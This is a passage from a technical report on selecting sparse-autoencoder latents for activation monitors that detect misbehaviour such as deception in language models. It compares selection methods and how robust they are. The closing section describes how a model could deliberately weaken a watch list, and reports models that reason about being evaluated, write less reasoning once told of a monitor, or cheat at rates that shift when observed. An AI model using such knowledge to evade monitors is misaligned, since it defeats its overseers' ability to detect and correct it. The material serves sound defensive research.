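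In almost all the temperature tests, sensors chosen by mutual information predicted the unmeasured values better than the same number chosen by entropy. For rainfall, the entropy criterion often needed several more sensors to reach the same accuracy. The researchers also tried three classical criteria from experimental design, which had the advantage of knowing the locations where accuracy mattered. On a subset of 111 rainfall regions, one of these did slightly better than mutual information. On all 167 regions, the computer had enough memory to run only two of them, and mutual information did better than both.

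Greedy selection came much closer to the best list than it is guaranteed to. On a small problem with 16 locations and up to five sensors, it was never more than 5% below the optimum. Lazy evaluation reduced the calculations for choosing 50 rainfall sensors from 7,125 to 1,172, and the time from 41.3 seconds to 8.7.

The quality of the covariance estimates mattered too. Some models assume that the correlation between two places depends only on the distance between them. One such model, built from 40 temperature sensors, predicted about as well as a more flexible model built from ten. Likewise, covariances between latents estimated on ordinary chat may not hold when the AI model works as a coding agent.

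These experiments measured average prediction error across a whole building or region. They support using mutual information to choose a few features that summarise many, but they didn't test whether the chosen sensors would detect a rare event, such as a small fire in one room.

### Information about a label

If the overseer has labelled cases, the objective can be the information that the list S carries about the label Y:

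I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | S).

Krause and Guestrin (2005), in *Near-Optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, use submodularity to give greedy selection a guarantee for objectives of this kind. The guarantee applies if the features are independent of one another among cases with the same label. The information can then be rewritten as H(S) − Σ H(X_j | Y), with the sum over the features in S, so the gain from adding feature j is

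H(X_j | S) − H(X_j | Y).

As the list grows, the first term can only fall and the second stays the same, so returns diminish. For example, suppose half the cases are deceptive and each feature independently matches the label 90% of the time. The first feature provides 0.53 bits, the second adds 0.21 and the third adds 0.12.

Krause and Guestrin tested this objective on temperatures from the same laboratory, using the average temperatures of overlapping areas in place of the label. Five sensors chosen for their information about those averages gave more accurate predictions than any set of up to 20 chosen by entropy. They also used 77 traffic detectors around San Francisco to predict regional speeds. In that test, detectors chosen greedily by entropy carried slightly less information about the regional speeds than detectors picked at random. An overseer who has labels should therefore not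 choose features by entropy just because it is easier to compute.

Latents are rarely independent among cases with the same label. For instance, two latents for threats will fire on many of the same threatening messages. Simple overlap like this still produces diminishing returns, but the guarantee no longer holds when features are informative only in combination.

### Deception as an exclusive-or

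Krause and Guestrin illustrate the problem with two fair coins and a label that is their exclusive-or, meaning it is 1 when exactly one coin shows heads. Each coin alone carries no information about the label, but the two together determine it.

Deception could have this structure. Suppose one feature is active when the model internally represents a claim as true, and another when its answer asserts the claim. The answer is deceptive when exactly one of the two is active. If the model represents half the claims as true and misstates 1% of them, equally often in each direction, then neither feature alone carries any information about deception, but together they carry all 0.081 bits of information about whether an answer is deceptive. Greedy selection finds a gain of zero for each and may fill the list with features that carry only a little information about deception.

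Treating the pair as a single candidate solves the selection problem, but a linear classifier still fails because no weighted sum of the two values separates deceptive cases from honest ones. The monitor needs an extra input that is 1 when the two features disagree.

### Relevance minus redundancy

Calculating I(S; Y) exactly requires the joint distribution of the whole list, and even ten on-off features have 1,024 combinations of values. A common shortcut looks only at pairs. Peng, Long and Ding (2005), in *Feature selection based on mutual information*, proposed minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance selection, or mRMR. At each step it adds the feature with the highest value of

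I(X_j; Y) − (1/|S|) Σ I(X_j; X_i),

where the sum runs over the features X_i already on the list. The first term is the feature's relevance to the label and the second its average redundancy with the list. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, show that many criteria of this type are low-order approximations to one exact problem, which is intractable.

When labels are rare, the two terms of mRMR are on different scales. If 1% of cases are bad, relevance can't exceed 0.081 bits, whereas two on-off features can share up to a full bit. A feature with a relevance of 0.04 bits removes about half the uncertainty about the label. But if it also shares an average of 0.05 bits with the features already listed, its score is −0.01, which is lower than the score of zero for a feature unrelated to the label or the listed features.

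The approximation does even worse on the exclusive-or. Suppose the feature for claims represented as true is the only one on the list. The feature for asserted claims has zero relevance on its own, and because it agrees with the listed feature 99% of the time, its redundancy is 0.92 bits. Its mRMR score is therefore that of a useless near-copy, even though the overseer wants to detect the rare cases where the two features disagree.

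Brown and colleagues conclude that another criterion, joint mutual information (JMI), offers the best trade-off between accuracy, stability and flexibility when data are scarce. JMI scores a candidate feature X_j by summing I(X_j, X_i; Y) over the features X_i already on the list. This ranks candidates by how much information about the label each adds, on average, to that from one listed feature. This average addition cannot exceed H(Y), so JMI avoids the mismatch of scales. In the deception example, it gives the second feature the full 0.081 bits. However, it offers no reason to pick the first feature of the pair, and on a longer list the averaging dilutes the second one's score.

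### Rare labels and noisy estimates

An overseer has to estimate all these quantities from data, and the estimates tend to be too high. Suppose the overseer has 10,000 cases, of which 100 are bad, and ten features that are unrelated to the label and each fire on half the cases. Each of the 1,024 combinations of features then contains about ten cases, and most contain no bad ones. Calculating the information directly from these counts gives about 0.034 bits on average, over 40% of the label's entropy, when the true value is zero.

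Fitting a classifier and scoring it on new cases is safer. H(Y) minus the classifier's average log-loss on the new cases estimates a lower bound on I(S; Y), because no classifier can use more information than the features contain. The drawback is that the classifier must be refitted for every candidate list. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), a study of which neurons encode grammatical properties, avoids this with a probe that works on any subset of neurons. For singular and plural in English, training this probe took a few minutes or less, while the method that retrains for each subset took several hours.

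Collecting equal numbers of bad and harmless cases to make up for rare labels can change which feature looks best. Suppose feature A fires on 90% of bad cases and 10% of harmless ones, while feature B fires on 40% of bad cases and no harmless ones.

| Share of cases that are bad | Information from A (bits) | Information from B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.531 | 0.236 |
| 1% | 0.025 | 0.028 |

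With a false-alarm budget of 1%, A is unusable as an alarm on its own, while B catches 40% of the bad cases. Measured on balanced data, A carries far more information than B, but at the realistic rate of bad cases B carries slightly more. An overseer who selects features on balanced data should therefore weight the harmless cases back up to their real frequency. Even then, information is only a rough substitute for detection within the budget, because B's lead is small even though A is unusable alone.

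In a large dictionary, irrelevant latents can also look informative by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with "knockoffs", synthetic copies that imitate the latents' correlations but have no connection to the label. A penalised classifier is trained on both the latents and their knockoffs. The procedure keeps each latent whose weight exceeds its knockoff's by a certain margin, which is set by counting how many knockoffs exceed their latents by at least that much. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, it kept 129 of 512 latents for judging whether film reviews were positive.

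This guarantee depends on knockoffs that match the latents' true distribution, but Enkhbayar used normally distributed ones. Enkhbayar also had only 4,096 sentences for estimating the covariances, and so first cut the dictionary from 32,768 latents to the 512 with the highest average activation. This filter would remove most rare danger signals before the test. A latent may also fail the test because a correlated latent already supplies the same information, so failure does not show that the latent is noise, contrary to Enkhbayar's suggestion.

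### Covariances for half a million latents

The first objective, predicting the unwatched features, needs no labels, so there is plenty of data. The obstacle is the covariance matrix, which for 512,000 latents has 2.6 × 10¹¹ entries and takes about 1 terabyte at four bytes per entry, or half that if the overseer stores each pair once.

The basic algorithm of Krause and colleagues takes on the order of k·n⁴ operations, or 7 × 10²⁴ to choose 100 latents from the full dictionary. Some of this work can be avoided by inverting the covariance matrix of the unwatched features, because the reciprocals of the inverse's diagonal entries give σ²(y | rest) for all of them at once. The inversion takes about n³ operations, which is 10¹² for a shortlist of 10,000 latents and 10¹⁷ for the full dictionary. Krause and colleagues also save time by ignoring small covariances, so that each location interacts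 only with its neighbours. This may also work for latents, since most pairs hardly ever fire together.

The normal distribution describes latents poorly because they are zero on most tokens. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared pairs of inputs to a model with 425,984 latents across 26 layers and found that only about 10,700 to 31,100 latents differed within a pair. Covariances between rare latents are also hard to estimate. If two independent latents each fire on 0.01% of tokens, each fires about a thousand times in ten million tokens, but the chance that they ever fire on the same token is only about one in ten. A sample of that size would reveal a strong link between two latents this rare, but it couldn't distinguish a weak link from none.

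The normal model also implies that the remaining uncertainty about y doesn't depend on the values of the watched features, so a fixed list is as good as one that adapts to the readings. For latents, the uncertainty probably does depend on those values. When a broad latent for biology is inactive, dozens of narrower ones are almost certainly zero, but when it fires, their values become uncertain. An overseer could watch the broad latent all the time and compute the narrower ones only when it fires.

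### Column subset selection

A cheaper approach never builds the full matrix. Chen, Ji and Saibaba (2026), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection*, choose k columns of the covariance matrix that preserve as much of its structure as possible, and place sensors at the corresponding locations. One of their methods starts with a procedure called greedy pivoted Cholesky:

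1. Record the variance of every candidate.
2. Pick the candidate with the largest remaining variance.
3. Compute its covariances with all the other candidates, which is one column of the matrix.
4. Subtract from each candidate's variance the part that the new pick predicts, given the earlier picks, and return to step 2.

In the three-feature example, this picks X3, then X1 or X2, leaving the last feature with a remaining variance of 0.19. For 512,000 latents and k = 100, the columns take about 205 megabytes instead of a terabyte, and the computation takes on the order of nk², or 5 × 10⁹, operations. Because latents are sparse, the overseer can compute a column from saved activations using only the tokens where the chosen latent fired.

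These picks could serve as the list, but Chen and colleagues add a second stage. It finds the k main directions of variation in the approximate matrix, then picks k candidates that represent those directions with as little overlap as possible. The second stage improved the score in their tests.

The score is ln det(I + Σ_AA/σ²), twice the quantity that Crowley and Esnaola studied. Column subset selection is therefore related to the entropy criterion, and it takes less compute. Like entropy, it favors features with high variance, and it doesn't approximate the mutual information between watched and unwatched features.

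Chen and colleagues first placed 30 sensors among 6,001 points along a simulated film of liquid. The column methods scored between 221.2 and 221.4, ordinary greedy selection scored 218.6, and all beat 10,000 random placements. They then placed 250 sensors among 44,219 points on the ocean's surface, where the full matrix was too large to form on their computer. Their placements again scored far above random ones.

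A higher score did not always mean better predictions. For one week of sea temperatures, a column method scored 1,074.8 and had a relative error of 7.8%, while an older method trained on five years of temperature data scored 754.6 and had an error of 6.8%. But over the following five years, the older method's error rose to about 15%, while the column methods stayed much more accurate. The column methods also used covariances from a smooth formula based on distance, and latents have no such formula.

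An overseer could use column selection to reduce 512,000 latents to a shortlist of 10,000, whose covariance matrix takes up only 400 megabytes, and then apply the mutual-information criterion to that shortlist. Features already known to signal danger should go straight onto the shortlist, because a rare one would probably have too little variance for column selection to pick it.

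## Testing the candidate lists against each other

Ranking, greedy coverage and information-based selection can each produce a list of k features from the same data, and the lists may have little in common. The table compares these methods for choosing 100 latents from a dictionary of 512,000. The two information objectives have separate rows because only one uses labels.

| Method | Labels needed | Near-duplicates | Cost | Guarantee | Typical failure |
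|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by saliency | Bad and harmless cases | Tends to select them together | One score per latent | Best list, if the features' contributions simply add up | Spends several places on the same cases |
| Greedy coverage | Bad cases to cover, harmless cases to set thresholds | Skips a copy that catches nothing new | 51 million simple counts, which take seconds | At least 63% of the best list's coverage of the collected cases | Ignores behaviours nobody has collected |
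| Information about a label | Bad and harmless cases, weighted by their real frequency | Rarely adds a copy | About two months if each calculation refits a classifier | At least 63%, if features are independent among cases with the same label | Misses features that are informative only together |
| Information about the unwatched features | None | May start with one of a close pair | A covariance matrix of 1 terabyte | None that applies to latents | Passes over rare signals unrelated to other features |

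### When the methods pick the same features

Suppose all candidate features are either on or off and fire on the same share p of harmless cases. Let d_j be the share of bad cases on which feature j fires. Feature j's difference in means is then d_j − p, and its coverage is d_j times the number of bad cases. Its information about the label rises with d_j as long as d_j is above p. The three methods that use labels therefore start with the same feature. If no two features fire on the same bad case, ranking and coverage produce the same list. If features overlap, the lists can differ from the second pick onwards.

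When features have graded values, the methods can disagree from the start. Suppose the list will hold 100 features, and each may exceed its own threshold on at most 0.01% of harmless cases. Feature X rises by one standard deviation on every bad case. Feature Y rises by ten standard deviations on 1% of bad cases and doesn't respond to the rest.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (in standard deviations on harmless cases) | 1 | 0.1 |
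| Information about the label, with equal numbers of bad and harmless cases | 0.16 bits | 0.005 bits |
| Bad cases on which the feature crosses its threshold | 0.3% | 1% |

X scores higher on ranking and label information, while Y scores higher on coverage. The better choice depends on how the monitor raises alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a hundred independent features like X would catch about 28% of bad cases if each had its own threshold, but nearly all of them if a single threshold were applied to their sum. Coverage is therefore a poor objective for a monitor that combines its features into one score. It suits a monitor with separate thresholds, and it will find a feature like Y that is the only one to respond to a rare and severe form of the behaviour.

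The objective that measures information about the unwatched features does not depend on the behaviour, so its list matches those from the other methods only by chance.

### How direct the evidence is

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare all three families on the features of a language model. Gurnee and colleagues included mutual information among their methods, but calculated it for each neuron separately, which makes it another kind of ranking.

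*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* comes closest to such a comparison. It labels each token with one of seven business topics, using 1,500 of 163,840 latents. It tests choosing the latents by total activation (which needs no labels), by how much they differ between topics, and with a penalised probe that takes some account of overlap. It then feeds each set of latents into three kinds of small neural network.

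On the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the rule that ignored labels did nearly as well as the two that used them. On the 4-billion-parameter version, its F1 scores were 87–92%, compared with 95–96% for the other two. The gap widened on text the model had written. One network assigned a requested topic to 69% of tokens when it used the most active latents, and to at least 95% when it used latents chosen with labels.

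The two rules that used labels were never more than 0.4 points apart on the main test, so accounting for overlap made little difference there. With 1,500 places, a list can hold many redundant latents and still have room for useful ones. The rules differed more when the researchers inserted jokes and small talk, which belonged to none of the seven topics. A network can flag such text only by being less confident about it. Confidence separated the inserted text from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 using latents from the penalised probe, compared with 0.59 to 0.90 using latents from the individual ranking. The ranking did better in two of the six comparisons.

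The study also trained the same kind of network on raw activations, and accuracy was about the same or slightly better. On the larger model, the networks trained on raw activations had roughly three to ten times as many parameters.

### Coverage and information in benchmark selection

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) includes all three families, but it addresses a different selection problem, choosing a few benchmarks to run on a new language model to predict its scores on all the others. The candidates were the benchmarks in 11 tables of public results, and Smola predicted the scores with a linear formula based on the correlations between benchmarks.

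One of the two coverage objectives, called facility location, gives each benchmark credit for its best substitute on the list:

F(S) = Σ_j max r_ij, with the maximum over all i in S,

where r_ij is the correlation between benchmarks i and j, or zero if it is negative. This is the weighted coverage objective used for detecting bad cases, with benchmarks in place of cases. The other coverage objective, explained variance, adds up how much of each benchmark's variance the whole list can predict. Smola compared both with entropy, with mutual information between selected and unselected benchmarks, with random lists, and with a simple ranking by average correlation with the other benchmarks.

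The table shows how well five benchmarks predicted the scores of models left out of the selection, measured as the share of variance explained (R²). A negative value means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

| Scores | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Ranking | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.875 | 0.890 |
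| 56 text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.687 | 0.744 |
| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.481 | 0.563 |
| 49 benchmarks with few shared scores | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.032 | 0.120 |

Across 32 combinations of table and list length, facility location did significantly better than the ranking in 22 and significantly better than mutual information in 15. It never did significantly worse than either. Explained variance did significantly better than facility location in six combinations, by at most 0.005.

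Mutual information did badly because it favors benchmarks that the others predict well, even if those benchmarks predict the others poorly. On the leaderboard data, it usually chose the overall score of a chat benchmark first. The other benchmarks together explained an estimated 95% of that score's variance, but the score alone predicted them with an R² of only 0.17. The usual first choice under explained variance, the astronomy subject of MMLU, had an R² of 0.53. An earlier version of the study had recommended mutual information because it beat entropy on short lists. Smola withdrew that advice after finding that the result came from rounding errors, which had broken a tie for entropy's first pick.

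Some of this also applies to watch lists. The objective used to choose a list should reward whatever the overseer will later measure, and a list can look good only because the data behind it are poor. On the 49 benchmarks with few shared scores, the lists chosen by explained variance had a predicted R² of 0.756 but an actual R² of −0.085, and no method was significantly better than random. When Smola chose benchmarks without considering a particular group, such as one type of embedding task, the resulting list predicted that group no better than a random list did. A watch list chosen without examples of a behaviour could have the same weakness.

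The strong performance of random lists probably does not carry over from benchmarks to latents. Benchmark scores vary in only a few ways, and most random sets of five subjects capture the two directions that account for 90% of the variance in the MMLU data. Most random sets of 100 latents would miss nearly every bad case. Smola also measured average prediction error, so the results don't show which objective is best for detecting rare events. A danger signal that correlates with no other latent would also score poorly under facility location, because it could represent only itself.

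### Shortlisting by saliency, then choosing greedily

An overseer can use a ranking to discard most of the dictionary and a greedy search to choose from the rest. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) use a similar two-stage method in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They take the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences in means, then fit a penalised regression that can set some of their weights to zero.

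The shortlist should be much longer than the final list. *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (2025) points out that screening features by individual relevance has the same drawback as ranking. Near-duplicates can therefore fill a short shortlist before the greedy search begins.

For a coding agent with three known behaviours and a list of 100 features, the procedure could be as follows:

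1. For each behaviour, take the 300 latents with the largest standardised difference in means and the 300 that catch the most bad cases at a strict threshold. The strict threshold keeps latents like Y on the shortlist.
2. Add probes on raw activations from several layers, and any pairs of features that seem likely to work only together. This gives up to about 2,000 candidates.
3. If the features will have separate thresholds, choose greedily by coverage. If the monitor will combine them, choose the feature that most improves the combined classifier on cases left out of its training.
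4. Compute how many uncovered bad cases each latent outside the shortlist would add to the finished list. If some would add many, the shortlist was too narrow.

Choosing 100 features from 2,000 candidates takes about 200,000 calculations, or under six hours if each calculation refits a classifier in a tenth of a second. The 63% guarantee for coverage is now relative to the best list that can be drawn from the shortlist, and only the last step shows whether the shortlist left out better features.

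Because the second stage is greedy, it can reach the same coverage with fewer features. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) sets the length of a list by coverage, taking the smallest k for which 95% of the tokens in a grammatical category activate at least one of the top k latents. But it adds latents in order of their probe coefficients, including any that cover no new tokens. In the earlier example with twelve bad cases, adding features in order of how many cases each catches would take all five features to reach 95%, while greedy selection needs three.

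### A test protocol

An overseer should compare the lists on data that played no part in choosing them:

1. Divide the cases into separate sets for selection, calibration and testing. Keep all versions of a prompt in the same set, as Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, did with 1,800 safety prompts. The selection set also serves for training the classifiers.
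2. Build a list with each method at several budgets, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300 features, using the same candidates and the same kind of classifier.
3. Build about 20 random lists of each length from the shortlist. Random lists from the whole dictionary would be too easy to beat.
4. Train a probe on all the raw activations and another classifier on all the latents.
5. Set every monitor's threshold on the calibration set, using at least 299 independent harmless cases for a 1% budget.
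6. Compare the shares of bad test cases that the monitors catch, and report the false-alarm rates they actually have on the test set.
7. Repeat the selection with each behaviour left out in turn, and test the resulting list on that behaviour.

The baselines help to locate a problem. If the greedy list is no better than random lists from the shortlist, its performance comes mostly from the shortlisting, and the simplest way of choosing from the shortlist is enough. If the full probe catches far more than any list, the activations contain a signal that the chosen features miss, and some places on the monitoring list should go to raw probes.

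Small differences between lists may be due to chance. If a list catches 70 out of 100 bad cases, the 95% confidence interval extends about nine percentage points either way. Running all the lists on the same cases and comparing them case by case gives a more precise answer. Repeating the test on new splits of the same data helps less than it seems to, because the training sets overlap. When Smola allowed for the overlap across 50 splits, the intervals became 2.6 times as wide.

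The overseer should also choose a method before looking at the test results. Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each of 113 classification tasks, then reported that method's test score. After adding classifiers built on latents to the options, they chose one for 14 of the tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Someone who tried many dictionaries and picked the best test score could have concluded that latents helped.

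### Unfamiliar text

A list that passes on familiar data may fail when the language, format or subject changes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared latents with raw activations in Gemma 2 9B under four difficult conditions: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. Latents gave no consistent advantage in any of them.

To test the effect of changing the text, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on eight ordinary datasets and tested them on altered versions, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The classifiers built on latents often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations, which agrees with Google DeepMind's results on harmful intent. In tests on several tokens, latents at first seemed to have an advantage, as in Tillman and Mossing's comparison, but it disappeared with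 better baselines.

The researchers suggest two explanations. The classifier may rely on latents that matched the label only by coincidence in the training data, or relevant latents may stop responding when the text changes. To test the first, they had a language model rank the top eight latents for each of three datasets by how relevant their descriptions were. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the highest-ranked latent responded to mentions of living rooms, and the lowest-ranked one to objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the highest-ranked latent raised AUROC on the altered text by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another, but the researchers concluded that the third task needed all eight. Checking descriptions can therefore help a little, but an overseer should test a shorter list before assuming it is more robust.

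### Latents that miss similar text

Even a relevant latent may activate on only some of the texts that fit its description. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that activate it. For each latent, Tian, Tian and Hu gave a language model 15 activating passages, asked it for ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many activated the latent.

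Tian and colleagues applied the test to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges confirmed that the missed passages were suitable, calling 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the latent. The study tested only about a fifth of the sampled latents, because it excluded those that fired too rarely or failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The results therefore provide little evidence about the very rare latents that an overseer might most want to watch.

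Sensitivity also depends on K, the number of latents a TopK dictionary allows to be active at once. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and measured how often the same latents stayed active in TopK dictionaries for GPT-2. Among latents active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as K rose from 32 to 128. Common latents were much more stable. Dictionary size made little difference when K was fixed. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries across seven types of SAE, but their dictionaries had up to a million latents, while the largest in the GPT-2 experiment had 12,288.

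In a TopK dictionary, a latent can drop out because others overtake it, even if its own value has hardly changed. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out after 94% of paraphrases, and those farthest from it after 0.6%. A monitor can avoid this by comparing each watched latent's value before the TopK step with a fixed threshold, though it will still miss a latent whose own value falls below that threshold.

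Some gaps follow a pattern called absorption. A dictionary is trained to use few active latents, so a general latent for mathematics may not activate on a passage about algebra if a more specific latent covers it. An overseer who watched only a general latent for weapons could therefore miss passages about particular weapons.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied absorption in 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words. In one dictionary, the main latent for words starting with "s" missed 682 such tokens, and a latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them. More often, many latents for particular words or stems each accounted for about 1% of the misses. In TopK dictionaries, the general latent's value was usually still positive when other latents displaced it from the top k, so reading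 the value before the TopK step should help here too.

Absorption is a reason to choose latents by coverage rather than by rank, because a low-ranked specific latent can catch the cases that the general latent misses. If the gaps are spread over dozens of latents, monitoring them all would take up too many places on the list, and a single probe on raw activations may be a better choice.

### Irrelevant changes to the prompt

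Mei and Ma examined a related problem, in which latents change because of something unrelated to the request. They used 1,000 prompts and 27 published SAEs for eight language models. Each prompt had versions with irrelevant context, a competing task, an instruction about how to respond, a formatting wrapper, extra punctuation or substituted words. They always read the latents at the same target word.

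Their redistribution sensitivity score looks for latents that change strongly and in a consistent direction. If a_j(x₀) is latent j's value on the original prompt and a_j(x_v) its value on version v, the change is

δ_v,j = a_j(x_v) − a_j(x₀).

The method first takes the 400 latents with the largest average |δ_v,j|. It then keeps those that respond to at least 80% of the changes, with at least 80% of the responses in the same direction. With five changes, at least four must move the latent the same way. From these, it selects up to 20 latents with the largest average changes and averages over them to get the score.

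Added context and wrappers produced higher scores than small edits in all 27 SAEs. They also changed which latents were active. With an irrelevant sentence added, about 46% of the latents active at the target word had not been active before, compared with 13% for word substitutions. On new versions of the prompts, the selected latents moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random latents from the same pool of candidates.

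Mei and Ma then tested whether these changes affected two linear classifiers of harmful prompts, one using latents from Gemma 3 4B and the other using latents from Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the classifiers on unaltered prompts and kept them fixed. For each test prompt and type of change, they used five altered versions to select latents and ten others to measure the effects. In a linear classifier, a latent's contribution to the change in score is its coefficient times the change in its value. The table gives the average size of that contribution on the ten versions.

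| Latents selected by | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution score | 0.240 | 0.370 |
| Similar coefficients to the latents above | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Largest coefficients | 0.110 | 0.188 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 11 to 17 partly because the score selects latents that move a lot, while both groups have coefficients of about the same size. The comparison still shows that the movement recurs on new versions, and that a latent's coefficient alone is a poor predictor of how much it will disturb the classifier. The contributions of the latents selected by the score were only about twice as large as those of the latents with the largest coefficients.

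The selected latents accounted for 43% of the total size of all latents' contributions in Gemma and 56% in Llama. When Mei and Ma instead selected latents by their measured contributions on the first five versions, the share rose above 90%. An overseer who already has a classifier should therefore use measured contributions. The redistribution score needs no labels, so it is more useful before a classifier exists.

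The classifiers' AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every type of change, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of decisions flipped. Replacing the selected latents' values with those from the original prompt corrected about 72% of the errors in both models. A monitor in use could not make this correction because it would not have the original prompt.

The redistribution score measures how much a latent is disturbed, and Mei and Ma did not test whether the selected latents were good detectors, so a high score is not a reason to put a latent on the watch list. The score is better used to check a finished list. If a latent has a large weight and moves whenever someone adds a formatting wrapper, the overseer can add wrapped prompts to the training and calibration data, or replace the latent with one that catches the same cases and moves less. These shifts occur without the model trying to avoid the monitor.

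### Dictionaries that change between training runs

A new dictionary may not contain the latents on the old list, even if the language model is the same. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations with different random starting points. They counted a latent as reappearing in another dictionary if the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of a latent there was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but many latents reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did.

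The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to punctuation or word fragments. Removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Together, however, they covered much the same region of the activations in every run, though each dictionary divided that region differently. A probe within the region may therefore be easier to reproduce than any individual latent.

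Instability alone is a weak reason to reject a latent that detects a behaviour well on new cases. Danger signals are rare too, and the latent's encoder weights keep working as long as the language model stays the same. But the overseer should not expect to find the same latent in the next dictionary.

Two dictionaries can perform similarly overall and still contain different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens gave reconstructions close to those of the full dictionary, but only 2% of latents matched strictly. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A monitor rebuilt on a new dictionary could therefore perform as well as before even though every label on the old watch list is out of date.

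### When a model update calls for a new selection

After updating the language model, the overseer should first run the old list on it with fresh harmless cases and the same bad prompts, and check that the new model still shows the behaviours. Detection counts as having fallen if it is below the minimum in the written specification or has dropped by more than the test's margin of error.

| Result on the updated model | Response |
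|---|---|
| False alarms exceed the budget, but detection is still adequate with a new threshold | Keep the list and the new threshold |
| Detection has fallen, but refitting the classifier restores it | Keep the list with new weights |
| Detection stays low after refitting, while a new probe on all raw activations still works | Select a new list |
| The raw probe fails too | Collect new cases or try other layers before selecting again |
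| Only one behaviour falls below its minimum | Search for features that catch the missed cases, and replace those that add least |
| Some watched latents now respond to different texts | Check their labels again, and replace them if they no longer help |
| A new dictionary replaces the old one | Select a new list, unless the old encoder weights still pass the tests |

To find latents that respond to different text after a model update, the overseer can adapt a measure from *SharedSAE* (2026), which uses one dictionary for several language models. The measure finds the 50 positions in a text collection where a latent activates most strongly in each model, then counts how many of those positions the models share. In a collection of ten million tokens, two unrelated sets of 50 would almost never share a position. The overseer could record each latent's overlap between two successive versions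 on which the list worked well, then examine any latent whose overlap is far lower after the next update.

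## Judging what the model can learn about the list

Rewordings and model updates weaken a watch list by accident, but a capable model might also weaken it on purpose. To do so, it would have to learn that someone is monitoring its activations, learn which features are on the list, and control those features well enough to change them without changing its behaviour.

A system prompt that mentions activation monitoring makes a model aware of the monitoring but gives it no knowledge of which features are on the list. "Knowledge" here means only that information in the model's weights or context can affect what it does. A model that has read the whole list, as a column of latent numbers, may still have no way to lower the activation of latent 41,207. The features can also stop responding to misbehaviour without either awareness or knowledge, because training can produce a model whose misbehaviour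 doesn't activate them. An overseer therefore needs separate evidence about whether the model is aware of the monitoring, whether it knows the list, and whether the features still respond.

### Awareness of monitoring

The newest models often show awareness of being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives examples. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning after being told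 about a monitor.

Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested in the model's activations. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how far that awareness shaped what the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at the level where the readouts tie the awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

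A model may behave much the same when it knows only that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect on its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was testing had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

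A smaller test seems to point the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. However, the line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's. It comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

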